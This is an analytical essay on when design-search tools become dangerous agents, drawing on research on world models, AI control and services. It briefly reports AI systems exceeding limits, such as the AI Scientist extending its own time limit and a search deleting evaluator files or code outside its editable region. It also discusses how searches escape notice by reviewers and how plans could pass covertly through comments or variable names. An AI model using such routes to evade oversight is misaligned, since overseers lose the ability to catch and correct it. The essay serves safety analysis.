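In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what a decision-maker must know to keep making good decisions after conditions change. One example is a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't learn its effects by making random decisions and watching the results.

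Their proof works out what the doctor knows from the doctor's decisions. In a simplified version, 20% of patients have a disease, the doctor flags a patient as either ill or well, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Now imagine a change that gives each patient the disease with probability q and otherwise does nothing. The chance that a patient is ill becomes

q + (1 − q) × 0.2

A perfect doctor who knows q and nothing else about the patient will switch from "well" to "ill" when the chance of illness passes one half, at q = 0.375. An observer who sees this switch can use the equation to recover the 20%. The observer can then imagine fixing another variable, such as whether patients smoke, and see whether the switching point moves.

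Richens and Everitt prove that with enough such changes, the decisions reveal a complete causal model. It specifies every variable that affects the outcome, which variables influence which others, and how strongly. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The decision-maker must do well under every local change to every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of these changes. Its decisions must also have no effect on the environment, just as flagging a patient doesn't alter the disease. The second assumption excludes robots, games and most of what people want agents for. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these cases, because they made that assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

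Richens and Everitt define agents as Kenton and colleagues do, so the theorem bears on how much a system must know to meet that definition. A system may need very little knowledge to adapt to one kind of change, but it needs a causal model to adapt to all kinds as soon as it learns of them, without trials.

### What an agent with many goals must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in sequence. They define a world model as any approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another.

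The proof shows how to recover an agent's model of the world from its choices. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time. The researchers give it the goal of pressing the button ten times and seeing the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one of the two outcomes. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance, but when r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. An observer who sees the robot switch to "at most" at 7 can conclude that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. Goals with more button presses narrow the range.

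An agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let δ be its maximum failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Some values of this bound show how the required accuracy depends on the agent's abilities:

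| Goal depth | Error when P = 50%, δ = 0.1 | Error when P = 50%, δ = 0.9 | Error when P = 1%, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 points | 75 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 22 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 7.1 points | 0.5 points |

Even an agent that usually fails must have a fairly accurate model if its guarantee covers very long goals. But the last column shows that an agent can be competent without knowing about rare events. At depth 100, an agent could treat an event that happens 1% of the time as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

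Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The result does not apply to short-sighted agents, which consider only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which button is most likely to open the door, but not how likely. It presses the same button whether the two buttons' chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even rough transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for such immediate goals.

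Their theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of the environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes good average performance instead of a guarantee on every goal, and proves that an agent with a partial view must remember whatever distinctions its tasks test. Even then, the agent need not know *counterfactuals*. It may know that each of two buttons opens the door half the time, without knowing whether the second would have worked on an occasion when the first failed. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent anything its goals never test.

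Neither theorem implies that CMA-ES has a model of anything, because CMA-ES pursues one score and adapts only through new trials. A language-model proposer that handles many unfamiliar tasks on the first attempt is closer to what the theorems describe. But they would apply only to the environments and goals in which it does well, so they would not show, for example, whether it has a model of the people running the search.

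### Why a model doesn't make an agent

Both theorems imply that a sufficiently general agent has a model, but it doesn't follow that anything with a model is an agent. A weather simulation, for example, has a detailed model of the atmosphere but doesn't choose anything.

Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction, that one can work out good decisions given a causal model and a measure of what counts as a good outcome. But someone still has to supply that measure, do the calculation and act on the answer. Similarly, a road atlas contains enough information to find the shortest route between any two towns, but someone has to work out the route and drive it.

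The theorems also don't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a model exists in the agent's policy, the rule that links situations and goals to actions. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. An observer could extract transition probabilities from the table, even though the agent would only look up entries.

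### A machine that forces outcomes

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device that achieves outcomes with no model at all. The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine, which resets time with a probability that depends on what happens. Outcomes with a low reset probability become more likely:

final chance ∝ ordinary chance × (1 − reset probability)

In his story, a wheelchair user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The user sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which quickly increases her distance. The pump almost always resets a future in which the user presses its Regret Button, but a burning beam crushes him before he can press it.

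In design-search terms, the pump is a random search over futures with no limit on the number of trials. Reality produces each future, and the reset rule scores it. Both disasters are evaluator exploits. The device has sensors and can match a photograph, but it has no information about mothers, fire or regret.

Whether the pump would usually deliver a rescue depends on the scoring, though some readers object that it would because firefighters rescue people far more often than buildings explode. Suppose that without the pump the mother has a 5% chance of rescue and a one-in-100,000 chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. One scoring rule resets time 99.9999% of the time if she is inside and never if she is outside. Under another, the chance of avoiding a reset rises tenfold with every 10 metres of distance, up to certainty at 100 metres.

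| Outcome | Ordinary chance | Final chance, inside-or-outside rule | Final chance, distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 95% | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| Firefighters carry her 30 metres away | 5% | 99.98% | 0.05% |
| An explosion throws her 100 metres | 0.001% | 0.02% | 99.95% |

The objection therefore holds for mild scoring rules but not for steep ones. The pump understands nothing in either case, and the scoring rule and the ordinary odds determine how dangerous it is.

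In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the example isn't about an AI and that he wasn't claiming an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. His point was that those values are too complex to express in a short wish. The story also shows that a world model isn't necessary for harm.

### A predictor that never acts

A world model isn't sufficient for harm either. A machine that could perfectly predict the result of any action, but did nothing except answer questions, would harm nobody if nobody asked it anything.

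This thought experiment has a practical counterpart in safety proposals to avoid the dangers of agents by building passive oracles, which Richens and colleagues call "essentially world models". The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* begins with a builder who similarly feels safe because the system is "just a GPT", a model that predicts text.

The predictor is reassuring only until someone asks it for a plan. If the wheelchair user asked it which sequence of events would move his mother furthest from the building, a correct answer could involve the gas main. The post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* attributes the problem to the difficulty of searching for plans that are both powerful and safe, which arises even for an oracle that only outputs plans. Another post, *LLMs as a planning overhang*, argues that models which forecast and plan would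 make any agent that can query them much more capable, though the models themselves are not the threat.

Whether a predictor acts also depends on how people use it, so one that never acts could start to without any change in the model. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), developers build language-model agents this way, first optimizing a model to predict text and then fitting it for control with tools and surrounding software.

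Even a predictor with no tools might act on the world if its training rewards accuracy and its answers affect events. For example, a forecast of a bank run can cause one, and a system that chose such forecasts because they come true would be acting through its answers. The news recommender that could become more accurate by changing its readers is a similar case.

### Errors that people can see

The Outcome Pump's failed futures never happen, so they have no consequences and nobody sees them. A blind searcher without a time machine has to make its errors in actual trials, which is the strongest reason to think that a world model matters. Someone who tries to enter a guarded building by trial and error will set off a lot of alarms. A planner with an accurate model of the building can make those mistakes in the model and walk through the right door on the first real attempt.

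A theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this argument some support. They observe that an agent might have to solve tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it. To do that across enough multi-step goals, it would need a world model. Demski's extreme case also supports the argument, since a search that can't run any trials first has to get its one attempt right.

A rough calculation shows how much visibility could help. In the earlier example of a shortcut with 20 choices, a blind search with partial credit needed about 72 trials. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing something wrong in each trial they review, independently of the others. The chance that they review all 72 and notice nothing is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%. The table compares this with a single attempt, and with a reviewer who looks at only one trial in a hundred.

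| Searcher | Real attempts | Chance that nobody notices, every attempt reviewed | Chance that nobody notices, 1 in 100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search in the world | 72 | 2.5% | 96% |
| Planner whose model is accurate | 1 | 95% | 99.95% |

The first row holds only if partial progress towards something harmful looks wrong, and often it doesn't. Karl Sims's creatures grew taller before they scored by falling over, and a reviewer could easily have mistaken each small increase in height for a harmless variation.

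The second row assumes an accurate model, and the accuracy must be very high. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would work. The planner's model correctly predicts success for every such plan, but it also predicts success for one in 1,000 of the plans that would fail. About ten of the selected plans then fail for each one that works, so the first real attempt succeeds only about 9% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, the model could wrongly predict success for only about one failing plan in 90,000. The essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* describes the same effect in chess, where two strong programs sometimes each estimate that they have a small advantage. A deep search tends to find positions that the program evaluates incorrectly, and may find a plan that works only in the model.

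A planner can allow for this by running a small experiment first, as a commenter on that essay suggests. But the experiment is a real action, and someone might see it. So the argument is strongest for planners with very good models and weaker for those that have to learn about the world as they go.

### Simulators and unread logs

A blind search can get the same advantage if it runs in a good simulator. Demski mentions that engineers train robot controllers in physics simulations because simulated trials use few resources. CMA-ES could test a million routes through a simulated building and return one that works on the first real attempt. Its proposer would still have no model of buildings, because the model would be in the simulator that somebody built for it.

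Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers for a fireball game entirely in a simulator, and the best ones did well in the real game. But the researchers needed scores from the real game to find out which simulator setting worked best.

A search is therefore not safe just because its proposer is blind. Anyone relying on visible errors has to check whether the proposer and evaluator together have access to a good model. A simulator still differs from a planner in that its trials pass through software people control, so people can record them and examine the failures. A planner's rejected plans may exist only as activity inside a neural network, where nobody can read them directly.

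A record helps only if someone uses it. Reviewing the 700 experiments in Karpathy's own trial at five minutes each would take a person more than 58 hours. If the person reads only a few, a blind search becomes almost as hard to notice as a planner, as the last column of the table shows. The logs of the cache-eviction searches already contained the programs that discarded nothing, but the researchers investigated because the final score looked suspicious.

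Seeing an error also does not necessarily stop the search. Another reader of the essay on optimization gives the example of corporations that reduce their taxes over the years by trying things and learning from the results, without a perfect model of the world. Tax authorities can see and reject many of these attempts, but the corporation also learns from a rejection what to change in its next scheme.

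## Which properties make a design tool an agent worth worrying about?

Whether a design tool has a world model doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. A predictor can model the world very well and harm nobody, and Yudkowsky's imaginary Outcome Pump could blow up a building with no model at all. Calling the tool an "agent" doesn't settle it either, because the word has no widely accepted definition, according to *The AI Agent Index* (2025). Researchers have proposed several lists of properties that matter, and conclusions about the same design search depend on the list used.

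### Three sets of criteria

Kenton and colleagues require only that an agent would act differently if it learned that its actions had different effects. Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor to look for cheese. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the opposite way, a mouse that was an agent would start choosing left. It could learn about the ice from repeated trials, without being told.

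Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is concerned with a much narrower class of systems, those that might take power away from humans. Such a system has three properties:

- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning* means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
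- *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent what would follow from gaining or losing power. The system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

A system can be an agent worth worrying about without having a single explicit objective, the ability to learn while in use, or any particular means of acting. A system that can only answer questions could qualify, and so could one whose parts don't plan individually. But Carlsmith excludes systems that only write plans, unless they choose their output to promote an objective of their own.

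*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the less anyone specifies how it should reach its goal, the more directly it affects the world, the more it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. For example, a system that produces a literature review from only a topic is more agentic than a search engine, which leaves the user to find, read and combine the papers. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from working unattended, which many factory robots do for long periods while affecting only the product.

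Suppose CMA-ES tunes the 14 settings of Karpathy's script overnight on an isolated computer. Kenton and colleagues would probably count the search as an agent, because it would settle on different values if the settings affected the score differently. Carlsmith would not, because CMA-ES doesn't use a model of the world to make plans. The search does fairly well on two of Chan and colleagues' criteria for agency, since nobody specifies how to lower the score and it acts as if pursuing that objective. It does poorly on two others, because it barely plans ahead and affects little outside the computer.

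The criteria also give different results for a language model that can only reply to prompts. Carlsmith could count it as a planner if it selected its replies to promote an objective, but Chan and colleagues would rate it low on directness because a person has to act on its replies before they affect the world.

These disagreements partly reflect different purposes, but they also affect what a cautious designer should do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) name three "pillars" of agency: the actions available to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. They claim that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. If they are right, a designer can remove whichever property is easiest to do without. If agency is the sum of how much a tool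 has of each property, removing one makes the tool less of an agent but may not make it safe.

### Six properties, with and without the others

These criteria suggest six properties to look for in a design tool.

A tool with *a model that includes the evaluator and its surroundings* can find an exploit that earns no credit until it is complete, which a blind search would almost never find. If the model also covers the people who read the results, the tool may also predict which exploits they would notice. This knowledge does nothing by itself, and computer security textbooks contain plenty of it, but it becomes worrying when a system uses it to choose actions or when a person asks for a plan and carries it out.

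*Goals that persist across calls* can make many separate outputs serve the same end. Bengio and colleagues argue that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, because preferring an outcome to its opposite is an arbitrary choice that the system has to keep track of. That state may be outside the proposer, in a scoring function or an instruction that a controller repeats in every prompt. A person can then change the goal by editing a file. A goal that training built into a model's weights could survive a change of prompt and would be harder to find. Persistence alone isn't alarming, since a thermostat can keep the same target temperature for years.

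*Planning over several steps* lets a tool accept a worse result now for a better one later. Suppose a redesign takes three edits, and the first two lower the score. A search that keeps only its best program abandons the redesign after one edit. A search that keeps every program, and returns to any given weak one in 2% of rounds, takes about 50 rounds to reach the second edit and another 50 to reach the third, even if the proposer makes the right edit each time. A planner can make all three edits before submitting anything. But planning within a narrow model is fairly safe. Carlsmith classifies the Go program AlphaGo as a planner without strategic awareness, because its models cover only the board.

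*Memory* lets a tool build on earlier attempts, including those that somebody caught and rejected. A file of old scores is harmless, and CMA-ES has this kind of memory. Memory also isn't always necessary for harm, because a system with a good enough model might succeed on its first attempt.

*Means of acting outside the proposed design* include editing the evaluator's files, renting computers and sending messages. Of the six properties, this one is the most likely to cause harm on its own. The evolved program that deleted its evaluator's answer files could do so because it had permission to delete files, even though it had no plan and no model of what it was doing. Such accidents can do a lot of damage, but people can usually stop them by removing the permission, and then restore the files.

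*An open search space* contains designs, exploits and agents that 14 numbers can't express. Random search over all possible programs would be practically harmless, because almost none of them would run. The same space is much riskier with a proposer that writes working code. If the evaluator runs that code on an ordinary computer, the tool can also act outside the design, even if nobody intended it to.

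An accident may therefore need little more than an open search space and access to something valuable. Carlsmith is worried about systems that actively work against correction, unlike nuclear contamination, which is merely hard to clean up. To resist correction deliberately, a design tool would need a model that includes the people correcting it, the ability to plan, an objective that lasts at least as long as the plan, and some way to act. Memory and an open search space would make it more effective.

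### Six tools compared

The table shows how these properties apply to typical versions of six tools. The language-model tools propose programs, and the circuit board is the one Layzell used to evolve his oscillators.

| Tool | Model of evaluator and surroundings | Where the lasting goal is | Planning over several steps | Memory | Acting outside the design | Open search space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
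| Random search over 14 settings | None | Evaluator | No | None used in proposals | No | No |
| Bayesian optimization over 14 settings | Scores only | Evaluator | Usually one step | Past scores | No | No |
| Evolution on a circuit board | None | Evaluator | No | Surviving designs | Disputed | Disputed |
| Independent language-model samples | Partial | Evaluator and prompt | Within one answer | None | Through code that the evaluator runs | Yes |
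| AlphaEvolve-style loop | Partial | Evaluator and prompt | Disputed | Archive of programs | Through code that the evaluator runs | Within the marked code |
| Coding agent with tools and network access | Partial, but it can look for more | Instructions, perhaps also the model | Yes | Session and files | Yes | Yes |

Only the coding agent has all six properties to some degree. Several of the other cells depend on how one draws the boundaries.

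The goal column lists where each tool's goal is because a yes or no would be misleading. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By that standard, even random search has a goal, because the loop returns the candidate with the best score, but the goal doesn't affect which candidates the sampler draws. Language models are harder to classify. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model trained only to match human text isn't goal-directed, but further training on instructions and human feedback typically makes it goal-directed. The design of the loop doesn't show what goals that training produced, or whether they last beyond the task.

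Bayesian optimization usually rates a candidate by the gain it might bring on the next trial. A version that simulated several trials ahead would plan, much as a Go program does. This would change the table cell but wouldn't make the tool much more dangerous, because it would still plan only over predicted scores.

Layzell's accidental radios arguably received signals without acting on their surroundings, though an oscillating circuit also emits a weak signal. The size of the search space is equally ambiguous, because the number of switch patterns is finite but what each pattern does depends on what is near the board.

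Similarly, a language model that only returns text can cause a file to be deleted if the evaluator runs its samples as programs. If the evaluator ran each program in secure isolation, with no network connection and no access to the scoring files, the cell would be "no". An engineer can check for this isolation without knowing anything about the model's goals.

### Is the whole loop one agent?

The planning cell for AlphaEvolve is disputed because no single part of the loop could plan across calls, but the parts together can pursue one score for thousands of rounds. The language model starts afresh on each call, the archive only stores programs, and the selection rule can't write code.

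*Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated research in cosmology, defines an agent as a language model together with its context and tools. The agent's policy is a probability distribution over actions, given a goal, the tools and the context so far. On this definition, the archive contributes to the agent by supplying its context. This answers the question only by definition and doesn't show how the combined system behaves.

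Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case from reinforcement learning. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. A detailed diagram shows two agents, because the actor's objective is a high estimate from the critic, while the critic's objective is accurate prediction. An analyst who treats the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world. A coarser diagram that combines them into one agent shows this incentive clearly.

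A design loop could mislead an analyst in the same way. Its language model may only write a plausible next version of a program, and its selection rule may only sort numbers, yet together they move steadily towards a high score. But parts that serve the same objective aren't necessarily one agent. When a human and a robot share a goal, the algorithm that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error.

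If a design tool adapts when its evaluator changes, that is weak evidence that the tool is dangerous, because even a loop with a random proposer adapts in this way. In an AlphaEvolve-style loop, too, most of the adaptation probably comes from selection.

The information the archive carries from one call to the next matters more. Bengio and colleagues say that someone could turn their proposed non-agentic system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into its next query. An AlphaEvolve-style controller feeds earlier programs and their scores into later queries, but these describe candidates and contain little about the people and machines around the search.

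An archive can also contain a world model. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a system that experiments with business software and writes down the rules it infers. Each rule pairs a condition with the change that follows. For instance, if changing an item's quantity also changes a total, the system may add a rule that links the two. It can refine or retire rules as the software changes. The world model is stored in this list of rules, so the next call can use it even though the language model learns nothing permanently.

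An archive of programs could carry plans too, if the programs include comments. One call might write a comment describing the next two steps of a redesign, and a later call might follow it. Carlsmith allows for planners whose parts don't plan, so a loop that worked like this could qualify. The loop would still need a selection rule that kept unfinished work long enough for the plan to succeed. An ordinary AlphaEvolve-style loop therefore seems to be one agent in the weak sense that it adapts as a whole, but not an agent that plans over the world.

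### Is agency the danger or a symptom?

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by a writer known as Veedrac, argues that looking for agency in a system's parts misses the source of the danger. In its main story, a builder has made a very capable text predictor with no memory, no wants and no long plans. The builder asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short script that does three things:

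1. It asks the model for a list of ideas.
2. It asks the model, in separate calls, for code that carries out each idea.
3. It runs all the code.

The builder doesn't run the script. If someone did, it might crash, or one of the calls might detect that the others were poorly coordinated and write code to track the remaining time. Another might save results to a database, and the branch with the database might then shut down less efficient branches. An agent would have formed around the model, even though the model never had that goal. On this view, agents appear because they are effective, so any strong enough search will find them.

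The story is a good argument against checking only the model. However, each step adds a property the builder had left out. The script repeats the goal in every prompt, the database provides memory, and running the code lets the system act. The story therefore also supports the view that these properties matter. It ends safely because the builder withholds one of them, and Veedrac acknowledges that one could draw this conclusion.

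Carlsmith gives a reason to care about agency even if strong optimization is the deeper cause. A system that doesn't seek power may do serious harm, but people have a better chance of containing it because it won't try to keep going when they intervene. This is right about deliberate resistance, but selection can produce similar behavior without intent. Ofria's digital organisms evolved ways around two of his attempts to control them, and nothing suggests that they intended to.

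Eric Drexler is more optimistic about strong systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observes that researchers usually imagine such a system as the mind of a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes thinking of it instead as a growing collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services CAIS* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler does not deny that people will build agents, but in a passage quoted on the EA Forum he calls them "a class of service-providing products" and not a necessary engine of progress.

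A day of Bayesian optimization on one graphics processor, ending with 14 numbers, fits the definition of a service exactly. So strong design tools need not be agents in any worrying sense. But a bound helps only if something enforces it. The AI Scientist, for example, edited its own code to extend its time limit. Services can also be linked together, as in Veedrac's script, which consists entirely of short, bounded calls. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* notes that services can include AI research itself. A defender of the services model could reply that every hand-over between services gives a person the chance to check what is happening, but this is convincing only if people do check.

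Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will discourage such checks. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. The pressure to remove the person grows as evaluation gets faster. In Karpathy's autoresearch, a person who spent one minute approving each five-minute trial would reduce the daily number from 288 to 240, which seems a small loss. If each trial took only ten seconds, the number would fall from 8,640 to about 1,230. These figures assume that the search waits for each approval and that reviewers work around the clock.

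Gwern also claims that agents will be better designers. Choosing which data to learn from, which experiment to run, and which settings or network architecture to use are all actions, and a system that learns to make these choices well will beat one that follows a fixed procedure. The best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by deciding not to take actions.

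Gwern states that the proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. A search with a few hundred trials may not meet this condition. On Karpathy's task, for example, TPE tuning 14 settings did as well as Opus 4.6 editing the whole script. Gwern also uses "agent" very broadly. Bayesian optimization already chooses its own experiments and adapts to the results, so it has some of the advantages Gwern describes without network access or goals of its own. The case for adaptive search is therefore stronger than the case for giving a design tool all six properties.

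### Knowledge without goals

Bengio and colleagues accept that agents are useful but think people can get much of the benefit without them. Their proposed *Scientist AI* has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data, giving more weight to those that are short and fit well. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories' predictions. The system learns from a fixed set of data and earns no reward for changing the world. It has no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

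This system could help with design by recommending informative experiments. If H measures uncertainty about which theory is true, the value of an experiment is

information gain = H(before) − expected H(after)

Suppose two theories about network depth are equally likely, which makes H equal to 1 bit. For one configuration, both theories predict a val_bpb of 0.975. For a second, one theory predicts 1.02 and the other 1.05. If the measurements are exact, testing the first configuration gives no information about the theories and testing the second gives 1 bit. An ordinary design search would prefer the first configuration, which scores 0.975. The Scientist AI would recommend the second, and people would decide whether to run it.

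But a user who wants a good design will eventually ask which configuration scores best, and answering that requires a search for high scores. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the risks could return if someone asks for plans of action. They also warn that a user could create an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers, which is very close to what Veedrac's script does. They propose having a second copy of the system estimate the chance that an answer will cause harm, and withholding the answer if that chance is too high.

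One argument is that even a reinforcement learning system used to tune hyperparameters would lack real-world agency, because its environment would be static and confined to the computer. This is plausible when the tool chooses 14 numbers. It's less convincing when a candidate can edit files on the same computer, because those files may include the evaluator or the limits on the search.

The proposal is also largely untested. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised theories that were short enough for a fairly small network to generate. It is not yet known whether a system that keeps knowledge and goals apart can match the best language-model proposers.

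### What a designer gives up

If a dangerous tool needs several properties at once, the practical question is which one a designer can withhold at the lowest cost.

A *fixed search space* limits the results little when it already contains good designs, as it seems to in Karpathy's task, but it can limit them a great deal when it doesn't, as with the four-polynomial version of the uncertainty inequality. People widened that space, and the search that followed still adjusted only a list of numbers. A designer can therefore keep the space fixed during each search and widen it between searches, though this means waiting for someone to think of a better space.

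*Narrow edits* preserve more freedom. AlphaEvolve found its method for multiplying matrices while changing only marked sections of a program, and Cheng and colleagues saw more exploits when models could rewrite whole files. However, some improvements need changes in several places, including unmarked ones. The software also has to enforce the restriction. In one of the cache searches, the model deleted code outside the editable section, and the program running the search accepted the change.

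Removing *memory* hurts most on problems that reward a long series of small improvements, such as the Heilbronn problem. A designer could instead remove only part of the memory, for example by keeping programs and scores in the archive but deleting the comments. This would make it harder for the model to pass plans from one call to the next, but not impossible, because variable names can also carry messages. It would also remove some useful explanations.

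Without *outside access*, a coding agent can still read error messages and test its work in an isolated copy of the project, but it can't look up a recent paper, install a missing package or rent another processor. People can supply papers and packages in advance, but they can't anticipate everything the agent will need. The comparison between single calls and Vesper's coding agents tested a set of tools together, so it doesn't show how much network access helps. It probably helps very little for a task like packing circles, where the evaluator is a short program and the answer is a list of numbers. Drug design is different because someone has to carry out the experiments. Bengio and colleagues would leave that work to humans, which protects against some actions but limits every trial to the speed of the people doing it.

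*Knowledge* may be the hardest property to withhold. A designer can hide the scoring code, but a language model has probably already learned how people usually score such programs. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a narrow model on one domain, or using a general model to train a narrower one. Such a model might know a lot about transformers but very little about people. It would also miss useful ideas from outside its domain, which are part of the reason to use language models as proposers.
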